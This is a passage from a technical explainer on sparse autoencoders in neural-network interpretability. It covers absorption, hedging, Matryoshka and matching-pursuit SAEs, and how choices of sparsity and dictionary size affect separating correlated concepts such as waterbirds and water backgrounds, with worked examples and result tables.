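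Peng and colleagues had no access to the true atoms, so they used the largest SAE's directions in their place. That makes those directions pure by definition, but it doesn't affect the percentages of words caught. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use 128 latents per input, as the largest did, instead of 32. In this case, tight sparsity contributed more to splitting than dictionary size did.

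The atomic theory suggests another explanation for the meta-SAE results. Leask and colleagues kept about 40 latents active as their dictionaries grew, and the larger SAEs may have learned molecules because this was too few. A meta-SAE trained on the directions of a large SAE with more active latents would test this, but neither group ran one. Peng and colleagues also did not test their predictions on the internal activations that Leask and colleagues used. If the theory also holds for those activations, enlarging ordinary SAEs with suitable sparsity might reduce the need for dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy, such as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

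Matching provides limited evidence about correlated concepts. If waterbirds nearly always appear on water, a latent that mixes the two could persist at every dictionary size. Matches between SAEs trained on different data are more convincing, but a mixed latent could still match if both datasets contain the correlation. The theorem assumes that, for any two atoms, each occurs without the other at least some fixed share of the time. Parent and child atoms violate this assumption, so a separate version of the theorem covers them. Peng and colleagues note that no method could disentangle two atoms that always occur together.

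### What a direction's geometry can separate

A meta-SAE has even less information than the first SAE because it receives the dictionary directions but not the inputs on which the latents fire. Suppose a dictionary contains the direction u + v for waterbirds on water, and no other direction contains u or v. Infinitely many other pairs of vectors have the same sum, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer any one pair.

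More latents don't help separate two parts that always occur together. If the latents for gulls, ducks and terns each consist of a species-specific part plus u (bird) and v (water), a meta-latent for what they share will also be u + v. To separate water from bird, the meta-SAE needs latents that contain v without u, such as those for boats or swimmers, or u without v, such as one for ducks on grass.

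Even a complete set of combinations doesn't determine the parts exactly. In the coloured-shapes example, adding any vector t to all three colours and subtracting it from all three shapes leaves every sum of a colour and a shape unchanged. The nine directions therefore can't determine how much of a component common to all coloured shapes belongs to "blue" and how much to "square". A separate latent for blue would favour the correct split, because a single meta-latent could then reconstruct that latent.

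The number of combinations also matters. Two types of bird and two backgrounds give four combinations, but there are also four separate parts (waterbird, landbird, water and land). A meta-SAE with four meta-latents can copy the combinations and use one at a time, so separating them has no advantage. With 20 species and four habitats, there are 80 combinations but only 24 parts, so separating them takes far fewer meta-latents.

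Working with directions could help because each latent counts once, however rarely it fires. If bird and background have a correlation of 0.9, only 5% of pictures show a mismatch. But if the dictionary has one latent for each of the four combinations of bird and background, half of its directions are mismatched, and the two concepts are uncorrelated across them. Subtracting the average of the two landbird directions from the average of the two waterbird directions then cancels the background and leaves only the difference between the two types of bird. A person would have to label only four latents to find this difference.

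None of the four studies tried this on a classifier with a known spurious concept. It would fail if the dictionary had no latents for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A dictionary that is too small or too sparse is likely to lack latents for such rare combinations.

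## Nested dictionaries and what correlation does to them

Large dictionaries can lose their general latents when only a few latents are allowed to be active at once, as happened to the latent for words beginning with "a" in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The Matryoshka SAE is designed to keep them. It trains several dictionaries of increasing size together, each contained in the next, so that general and specific latents can coexist. This counteracts feature absorption, a distortion that affects parent and child features, but makes feature hedging more likely. Hedging matters more than absorption for spurious concepts because it needs only a correlation between two features.

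### Absorption in numbers

Let p be the direction for punctuation and q the direction for whatever sets a comma apart from other marks. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. A full stop then has the activation p, and a comma has p + q. Suppose that 40% of punctuation marks are commas. Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, reconstruct every mark exactly:

| Dictionary directions | Activations for other marks | Activations for a comma | Average active latents | Average sum of activations |
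|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| p and (p + q)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.0 | 1.17 |

The second dictionary has the lower sparsity penalty because a comma needs only one active latent instead of two. Training therefore favours it, although the first dictionary has the true directions. In the second dictionary, the comma latent has absorbed the punctuation direction, and the punctuation latent no longer fires on commas, so it misses 40% of punctuation.

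The fault is in the encoder, which can use the weights p − q. These give 1 for a full stop and 0 for a comma, so the punctuation latent does not activate on commas. The fault is hard to see in the dictionary because the latent's direction there is still exactly p.

Absorption also makes ablation less precise. Ablating the punctuation latent leaves commas untouched, so much of the punctuation concept stays in the activations. Ablating the comma latent removes both p and q, whereas in the first dictionary it would remove only q.

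*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a real example. A latent for "starts with S" may fail to fire on the word "short" because a latent for that word fires instead. To detect such cases, researchers train a linear classifier for the general concept and look for inputs on which the classifier responds strongly but the latent does not. If another active latent points partly along the classifier's direction, it has probably absorbed the concept.

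A bird and its background can each occur without the other, so they are not parent and child, and absorption causes reconstruction error. If the water latent points along (waterbird + water)/√2, the dictionary can't accurately reconstruct water that appears without a waterbird, and the error is at least half of that activation's squared length. The sparsity penalty can still outweigh this error if such exceptions are rare. With λ = 0.1 and the best possible activations, the mixed dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one when water appears with a waterbird more than about 8.4 times as often as without one. If 95% of pictures of water show a waterbird, the ratio is 19, so a strong spurious correlation can have much the same effect as a true hierarchy.

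### How a Matryoshka SAE works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named the design after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the whole dictionary. Each size defines a smaller SAE that consists of the first m latents only. Its reconstruction is

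x̂(m) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a

where each z is a latent's activation, each d is its dictionary direction, and a is the usual offset. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the sizes:

‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖² + αL_aux

The last term is a standard addition that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs once per input, and all five levels share its output. BatchTopK makes the activations sparse by keeping the largest ones across a batch of inputs and setting the rest to zero. With K = 40, an input has 40 active latents on average, but a complicated one can have more.

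The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last ones contribute only to the largest. Training therefore pushes the first latents to reconstruct every input as well as possible by themselves, which favours directions that are useful on many inputs, and later latents can add details.

The punctuation example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the punctuation latent and the outer level contains both latents. If the punctuation latent does not fire on commas, the inner reconstruction of a comma is zero, with an error of ‖p + q‖² = 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore raises the average inner error over all punctuation marks from 0.4 to 0.8. With λ = 0.1, it lowers the sparsity penalties of the two levels by only 0.06 in total, so absorption no longer reduces the total loss.

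This protection depends on which levels the latents are in. If parent and child are both among the first 2,048 latents, every term of the loss includes both, and training encourages absorption as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. Two correlated concepts that are equally common, such as a type of bird and its habitat, could easily end up at the same level, where nesting would not help separate them.

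Zaigrajew and colleagues built a Matryoshka SAE in 2025 for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. Their SAE nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. It reconstructs each activation from its few strongest latents, then from progressively more, and can choose them from the whole dictionary each time. No latent has a fixed level, so the argument about a parent in an inner dictionary doesn't carry over directly.

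### Results on absorption

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with 20 known features, arranged in a tree so that each child occurred only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, absorption kept the parent latents from firing whenever a child was present. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size, with nested sizes drawn at random during training, recovered the true directions almost exactly, and its parent latents fired whether or not a child was present.

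Results were similar in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one latent that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and a latent for female names with no such exceptions.

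On Gemma-2-2B they measured absorption by the first letters of words, as in the "short" example. The following results are for SAEs with an average of 40 active latents (L0 = 40):

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less accurately, but at higher L0, replacing Gemma's activations with either SAE's reconstructions worsened its predictions about equally. The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, it improved or stayed level on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

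Bussmann and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs on the dictionary directions, with a quarter as many latents as the original dictionary and four active per direction. For the largest dictionaries tested, which had 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary SAE's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. Less absorption should lower this percentage, because latents that have absorbed the same parent share its direction, which a meta-SAE can use to explain their variance.

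The comparison measures only what latents share, so a trace of water in a single waterbird latent would hardly affect it. The first-letter test is also limited for correlated concepts, because a word always determines its first letter. Neither test includes two features that occur together often but not always.

Models trained on chess and Othello allow a more direct check, since researchers know which features of the board position an SAE should recover. Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs at recovering these features, and on the chess model they did somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 is a large fraction of its capacity.

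### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

An SAE with too few latents has a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies it with the smallest possible example, in which the data contain two features with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ and the SAE has one latent. Ideally, that latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

Training produces this result when the features are independent, although part of f₂ ends up in the SAE's constant offset. If f₂ occurs only with f₁, and in 20% of the cases where f₁ is present, the latent instead contains about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁.

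A short calculation gives nearly the same number. When f₁ is present, the activation is f₁ in 80% of cases and f₁ + f₂ in 20%. A latent along f₁ has an error of 1 whenever f₂ is present, or 0.20 on average. The direction with the smallest average error, ignoring the offset, is f₁ + 0.24f₂, with an error of 0.15. Training mixes the features because reconstructing both cases imperfectly gives a lower average error than reconstructing the first perfectly and missing f₂ entirely in the second.

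Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging, and it can happen without a hierarchy. In their next experiment, f₁ is present in a quarter of the inputs, and f₂ occurs with probability 0.2 when f₁ is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The correlation between them is only 0.13, but the latent still mixes them when the weight of the sparsity penalty is 0.001.

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the latent represented f₁ alone. A latent that contains some f₂ also fires on inputs with f₂ alone, and a high penalty discourages these extra activations. A high penalty does not help when a child feature never occurs without its parent, because mixing the child into the parent's latent causes no extra activations.

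It also fails when the correlation is negative. When Chanin and colleagues reversed the two probabilities, the latent contained a negative amount of f₂, and raising the penalty did not change this.

An SAE with two latents recovered both features exactly under both positive and negative correlation, even at the low penalty. Correlation alone therefore did not prevent separation in this example, but it became a problem when one of the features had no latent of its own.

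Hedging and absorption differ in almost every respect:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction loss |
| Dictionary size | Worse in wide dictionaries | Worse in narrow ones |
| Features affected | Parent and child | Any correlated pair |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Encoder and dictionary direction | Changed in different ways | Changed in the same way |

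Shrinking a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should move out of the old latent's dictionary direction. They measured hedging as the average movement along the new latents' directions, minus the movement along random ones. They used dictionary directions to exclude absorption, which would change a parent latent's encoder but not its dictionary direction.

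On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but some remained even at 65,536 latents. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. These two features are related much like an object and its usual surroundings.

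### Hedging in the inner levels

Each inner level of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow dictionary that has to reconstruct every input on its own, so it is prone to hedging. In the punctuation example, the inner level has one latent to represent both p and p + q. When 40% of the punctuation marks are commas, the reconstruction error is 0.4 if the latent points along p, and reaches its minimum of 0.2 if it points along p + 0.5q. The inner loss therefore pulls the punctuation latent toward commas. The outer level has a separate latent for commas, so the outer loss pulls the punctuation latent back toward p, and training leaves it between the two directions.

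A spurious concept can get mixed into another concept's latent for the same reason. If the inner level has a latent for waterbirds but water only has one at an outer level, including some water in the waterbird latent reduces the inner error. The outer level can't fully undo this, because it uses the same waterbird latent. So nesting doesn't help when bird and background are at the same level, and it encourages mixing when they are at different levels.

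Chanin and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that the two distortions have opposite effects on the parent's encoder. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child and absorption a negative amount, so the right mixture of the two could cancel. They multiply the loss of each level by a weight β:

β₁·(loss of level 1) + β₂·(loss of level 2) + … + βₙ·(loss of level n)

Equal weights give the ordinary Matryoshka SAE. If only the outermost level has a positive weight, the result is an ordinary SAE.

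The test of this "balance Matryoshka SAE" used a parent feature with three children, each present in 15% of the cases where the parent was. The inner level had one latent. An inner weight of zero led to absorption and a very large one to hedging. At 0.25 the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

The cancellation depends on how often the children occur. When the three children had probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best value, 0.17, the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child, and the rarest child absorbed part of the parent. In a real model every parent has children with different frequencies, so Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, though they have not tried this.

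The Gemma-2-2B experiments used five levels, with 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each level a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32 and the outermost a weight of 1, worked best on several measures. At this setting, single latents detected concepts better than those in an ordinary SAE or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE. Ablating the latents for one class also did less damage to the classifiers for other classes, and absorption remained low.

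The score for removing spurious concepts did not follow this pattern. It was better when the inner levels had more weight. Chanin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why, since this score should measure much the same thing as the class-ablation test. Bussmann and colleagues had seen a related effect when they weighted each level by the number of latents it adds, which gives the inner levels very little weight. The reconstructions degraded Gemma's predictions less, but absorption and the spurious-concept score got worse. The balance of weights that minimises hedging may therefore not be the best one for removing spurious concepts.

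### Mixing caused by too low an L0

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it is limited to using too few latents per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with five features with perpendicular directions. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains 2.0 features on average. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated.

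An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2.0 learned all five feature directions correctly. The researchers then started another SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the last four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another. With negative correlations, the added components were negative. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. Mixing increased as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

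The mechanism is similar to hedging. If an input contains three features and only two latents can fire, the reconstruction misses one feature completely unless the active latents contain some of it. Latents reduce the average error by adding a bit of a feature that is probably present or subtracting a bit of one that is probably absent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work through a case with two features and only one active latent. f₁ occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. With the correct directions, the SAE misses f₂ whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.4. If the first latent points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ instead, the error falls to 0.154.

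Their calculation keeps the second latent fixed at f₂. If it can also move, the directions f₁ and f₁ + f₂ reconstruct every input exactly with one active latent. This is the absorbed dictionary from the punctuation example, so a strict limit on active latents favors absorption just as the sparsity penalty does.

They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error if some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, so training moves away from that dictionary even when it starts there. The proof only requires that features sometimes occur together, which uncorrelated features can also do, yet uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiment. This may be because the proof covers SAEs without offsets, while a real SAE can put the average amount of a missing feature into its offset.

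A larger test had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed features in every latent. At 18, it still mixed features, but many latents remained correct. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which would rank the correct dictionary below the one with mixed features.

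Raising L0 later doesn't fully repair the damage. When training started with an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11, many latents stayed wrong. When it started at 20 and moved down to 11, the SAE found the correct features.

The negative amounts are a particular problem for anyone who wants to remove a concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. Ablating that latent would add a small amount of "Harry Potter" to the activation.

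### Detecting a wrong L0

In a real network nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to estimate it from the dictionary alone, by averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If the true directions are perpendicular, mixing a common feature into many latents makes their directions more similar. For example, two latents that each contain 0.3 of the same extra feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature test, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

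To use the measure, researchers train SAEs of the same size at a range of L0 values and plot c_dec against L0. On Llama 3.2 1B, the curve had a clear minimum. On an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range and rose sharply only at low L0. In both models, the point just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, where small groups of latents were also best at detecting concepts.

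Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this method is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best value, and they recommend combining it with other tests where labelled data exist. It also requires training many SAEs. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

A single value of L0 may not suit every latent either. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that it was too low for some and too high for others.

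c_dec has another weakness that matters for spurious concepts. Like Erogullari and colleagues' orthogonality penalty, it depends on the true directions being close to perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that c_dec was still lowest near the true L0 when features had small random overlaps, but they did not test the kind of overlap that Prieto and colleagues found, where words that occur together have similar directions.

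Second, like Erogullari and colleagues' average orthogonality, c_dec can miss a single mixed pair. The language-model SAEs had 32,768 latents, which form about 537 million pairs, so a good value of c_dec can't confirm that a particular spurious concept is separate.

The estimates mean that part of the ordinary SAE's absorption in the Matryoshka results may be due to excessive sparsity, as the experiments by Peng and colleagues also suggest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at 200 to 250, and most of the public SAEs they surveyed are below 100. The absorption rates of 0.49 and 0.05 come from the same layer at an L0 of 40. But Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 of up to 320 and found less absorption with nesting across a wide range of sparsity levels, so a low L0 probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

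Nesting makes it harder to choose L0, because the right value depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 was close to 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features an input contained on average. Some hedging remained even at that L0. A Matryoshka SAE contains dictionaries of several sizes but has only one setting for the total number of active latents. In the SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 were active, 22 of them among the first 2,304. Training produced that split, and nobody has tested whether 22 is the right L0 for the inner dictionary.

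With enough latents and the right L0, ordinary SAEs separated correlated features without labels. In the five-feature test, the correlation was 0.4, strong enough to distort a difference of means considerably, but each of the last four features still occurred without the first in more than a third of its appearances. Neither study of mixing tested features that occur without each other as rarely as waterbirds and water do in the Waterbirds training set.

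## Extracting concepts one at a time from the residual

An ordinary SAE's encoder computes every latent's activation in a single step. Matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm that Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, picks one dictionary direction at a time, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next from what remains. This works well when a dictionary contains many similar directions. But if one direction merges two concepts that occur together, the algorithm tends to pick that direction first, and then little of either concept remains.

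### How matching pursuit works

Suppose every dictionary direction has length 1. The residual r starts as the activation x, and each round has three steps:

1. Calculate the inner product of r with every direction and pick the direction d with the largest.
2. Add that inner product, z = d·r, to the activation of the latent for d.
3. Replace r with r − z·d.

The algorithm stops when the residual is small enough or after a fixed number of rounds.

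Suppose the direction for gull is (1, 0, 0), the direction for tern is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the direction for water is (0, 0, 1). Gulls and terns look alike, so their directions have a cosine of 0.8. A photograph of a gull with some water has the activation x = gull + 0.5·water = (1, 0, 0.5).

| Direction | Inner product with x | Inner product after subtracting the gull |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 1.0 | 0 |
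| Tern | 0.8 | 0 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An encoder that ranks the directions by the first column and keeps the top two would pick gull and tern, and miss water. Matching pursuit picks gull first and subtracts it, which also removes the false signal for tern. It then picks water, which makes the reconstruction exact.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues built this procedure into an SAE called the MP-SAE. It uses the dictionary both to pick latents and to rebuild the activation, so it has no separate encoder matrix. Each round acts as one layer of a network, and training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the error left after the final round.

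The encoder of an ordinary SAE can learn weights that correct for overlaps like the one between gull and tern. But it can't cancel all of them exactly if the dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, as most SAE dictionaries do. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), notes that one-step recovery is guaranteed only when all the directions are nearly perpendicular. Matching pursuit can also succeed when strong overlaps occur only within small groups of directions.

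Extra rounds also never increase the reconstruction error, so users can change the number of active latents after training. Using activations from the image model DINOv2, Costa and colleagues found that the error of an SAE trained to use a fixed number of latents could rise when it was allowed to use more, while the MP-SAE's error kept falling.

However, each new residual is perpendicular only to the latest pick, so the activations can be wrong when overlapping concepts are present together. For gull + 0.5·tern, the algorithm picks gull at 1.4 and then tern at 0.18. No direction then has a positive inner product with the remaining residual, so the MP-SAE can't reduce it further. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a variant that refits all the activations after each pick, would give the correct values of 1 and 0.5.

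### Conditional orthogonality

Costa and colleagues designed the MP-SAE for hierarchies with a particular geometry, which they call conditional orthogonality. Each concept i has a level ℓ(i), and the directions satisfy

dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Concepts on different levels therefore have perpendicular directions, while concepts on the same level may have directions that overlap. The direction for "bird" would be perpendicular to those for "gull" and "tern", which could be similar to each other. The definition follows work by Park and colleagues, who found that parent and child concepts in language models tend to have perpendicular directions.

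Sequential extraction suits this geometry. Subtracting "bird" leaves the component for the species unchanged because the two are perpendicular. The correct species then has the largest inner product among its siblings, and subtracting it also removes the siblings' false signals. This argument assumes only one concept per level is present. If two overlapping siblings are present, the activations are wrong, as they were for gull and tern.

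The assumption fits a bird and its background poorly. If they are on different levels, their directions must be perpendicular, the same constraint that Erogullari and colleagues' penalty imposes. If they are on the same level, their directions may overlap, but most pictures contain both.

### Results on an artificial tree

Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on 20 known concepts, using data adapted from Bussmann and colleagues' test of Matryoshka SAEs. Eleven of the concepts were top-level, and three of those had three children each. They varied the cosine between concepts with the same parent and compared the MP-SAE with a ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE.

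| Cosine between siblings | MP-SAE | ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact recovery | Absorption | Sometimes avoided absorption, but gave siblings negative overlaps |
| 0.3 | Exact recovery | Absorption, with some sibling overlap preserved | Inconsistent on absorption; missed the sibling overlap |
| 0.6 | Partial recovery of the overlaps; hierarchy better preserved | Sibling overlap partly preserved | Missed the sibling overlap |
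| 0.9 | Degraded; kept one child per parent | Degraded; some similarity among children preserved | Degraded |

"Exact recovery" means recovering both the directions and the activations exactly. The Matryoshka results were less consistent than those of Bussmann and colleagues, who reported almost exact recovery on their version of the data. The training details therefore probably matter.

The cosines measure how similar the directions are, not how often the concepts occur together. Each input contained one top-level concept and at most one of its children, so siblings never occurred together. The experiment shows that the MP-SAE can separate similar concepts that never occur together. A bird and its background are the opposite case, because they occur together even if their directions are perpendicular.

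The data also had as many dimensions as concepts, unlike the activations of large networks. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a harder test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features. MP-SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but matched the true features best.

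### Results on vision and vision-language models

That finding limits what we can conclude from reconstruction results. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on the final-layer activations of four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with 25 times as many latents as dimensions. At equal sparsity, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance in all four models. They take this as indirect evidence that the MP-SAE finds features a one-step encoder can't find, but the MP-SAE could also be fitting noise more flexibly.

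They also measured how much the directions overlap, using the Babel function. For a chosen number r, this is the largest possible sum of absolute cosines between one direction and r others. In the example with gull, tern and water, the value for r = 1 is 0.8, the absolute cosine between gull and tern. The MP-SAE had higher values than the other SAEs for the whole dictionary but lower values for latents active on the same input. So it learned many similar directions but seldom used them together, as we would expect from the algorithm.

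The most distinctive result comes from the shared image-and-caption space of models such as CLIP. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with five active latents per input, and calculated a modality score for each latent:

score = average activation on images / (average on images + average on captions)

Scaling the captions corrected for their larger number. A latent with average activations of 3 on images and 1 on captions would score 0.75. In standard SAEs, most latents scored near 0 or 1, so they responded almost only to captions or almost only to images. In the MP-SAE, many latents scored in between.

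Their explanation is that the first rounds remove what is specific to images or captions, which leaves shared content such as "zebra" for later rounds. If so, working on the residual would have separated two factors. But an intermediate score shows only that a latent is active on both images and captions. A latent that fits leftover noise could have the same score, and the researchers did not test whether ablating these latents removes a shared concept.

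### When the first pick merges two concepts

Suppose a dictionary contains a bird direction (1, 0), a water direction (0, 1) and a merged direction (0.707, 0.707). A picture with both concepts at full strength has the activation (1, 1). Its inner products are 1 with bird, 1 with water and 1.41 with the merged direction, so matching pursuit picks the merged one. Subtracting 1.41 × (0.707, 0.707) leaves (0, 0), and the algorithm stops without using the separate directions.

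The strengths don't have to be equal for this to happen. If they are a and b, with a the larger, the merged direction wins whenever

(a + b)/√2 > a

which means that b is more than 41% of a. Three cases show the effect:

| Activation (bird, water) | Latents picked | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Merged 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0.6) | Merged 1.13, then bird 0.20 | (0, −0.2) |
| (1, 0.4) | Bird 1.00, then water 0.40 | (0, 0) |

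In the second case, the first subtraction removes 0.8 of each concept, but the picture contains only 0.6 of water, so the water latent stays at zero even though the picture clearly shows water. Ablating the water latent to remove the background would change nothing, and ablating the merged latent would remove most of the bird.

Refitting the activations doesn't solve this. In the second case, OMP would reach an exact reconstruction with 0.85 of the merged direction and 0.40 of bird, still without water. Revising early choices doesn't solve it either. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proposes the IHT-SAE, which updates all its latents from the residual in every round and then keeps only the largest. This can correct some greedy mistakes, but for (1, 1) the merged direction is also the sparsest exact answer, so a perfect search for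 sparsity would choose it too.

The problem therefore starts with the dictionary, since matching pursuit would separate bird and water in all three cases if the merged direction weren't there. Conditional orthogonality would exclude the merged direction if bird and water were on different levels, because that direction overlaps with both. But the MP-SAE doesn't enforce this condition on its dictionary, and a merged latent saves a round on every picture that contains both concepts.

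When the relative strengths of two correlated concepts vary, merging them into one direction adds reconstruction error during training, because a single direction can't exactly reconstruct both (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). In the artificial tree, the strengths of parent and child varied independently, which may have helped the MP-SAE avoid merging them.

When Costa and colleagues trained an MP-SAE with 1,000 latents on images of handwritten digits, the latents it picked in early rounds tended to look like whole digits, and later ones like single pen strokes. They interpret this as a hierarchy from coarse to fine. A whole digit is also a merged direction for strokes that usually occur together. Picking the whole digit first is useful for describing digits, but the same preference would pick "waterbird on water" before its parts.

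Vompa found that greedy subtraction suits language models, where the strengths of the active features fall off steeply. Greedy subtraction had a smaller advantage over other strategies in image models, where the strengths are more even. The bird example is consistent with this, because the algorithm separates the two concepts only when one is much stronger than the other.

### Fixing the hierarchy in advance

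Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP) avoids learning a dictionary. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, take the hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They represent each class by the average CLIP activation of its images, and each broader category by the average of its children. The dictionary contains the top-level categories and the difference between every other category and its parent. A cat is then a sum of three directions:

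cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

Without the differences, the sparsest explanation of a cat picture would be the single direction "cat", which explains nothing.

To describe an image, HCEP starts with the top-level categories. At each later step, it searches only the children of the concept it last selected and, like OMP, refits all the strengths. An early mistake would send the search down the wrong branch, so HCEP keeps several partial paths (32 on ImageNet) and chooses the one with the smallest residual.

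Nguyen and colleagues compared HCEP with ordinary OMP on the same dictionary and with a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which learns from labels to predict every concept. They also compared it with hierarchical nearest neighbour, which moves down the tree by choosing the closest category at each level. In the table, precision is the share of selected concepts that are on the correct path, and recall is the share of concepts on that path that the method selected.

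| Method | Accuracy, 12 images per class | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, all images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMP | 45.8% | 15.6% | 36.6% | 70.7% | 17.5% | 41.0% |
| Hierarchical nearest neighbour | 28.1% | 47.9% | 44.1% | 15.7% | 34.9% | 28.7% |
| CBM | 24.7% | 30.5% | 60.0% | 78.5% | 45.6% | 97.3% |
| HCEP | 52.1% | 71.2% | 71.8% | 65.2% | 70.1% | 71.1% |

With 12 images per class, HCEP was best on all three measures. With all the images, it still had the highest precision, but it was less accurate than OMP and the CBM, and the CBM recovered nearly the whole path.

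The precision figures exaggerate HCEP's advantage over OMP. The comparison allowed 14 active concepts. If OMP always used all 14, its precision and recall imply that a correct path has only about six concepts, so its precision could not have exceeded about 43%. Recall is a fairer comparison because extra picks can raise OMP's recall but not lower it. HCEP's recall was still nearly twice OMP's with 12 images per class.

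### What a known hierarchy buys and costs

Restricting the search to one branch removes most wrong candidates. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the restriction can guarantee exact recovery where the standard OMP guarantee fails, provided every earlier pick was right. The hierarchy also supplies names for the concepts and prevents inconsistent explanations, such as "vehicle" for a cat.

HCEP requires a good hierarchy and labelled images for the classes in it. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the researchers used a language model to generate the hierarchy, and they warn that a poor one can produce wrong explanations. HCEP also takes more computation than OMP because it searches over several paths, and it assumes that every image belongs to one of the known classes.

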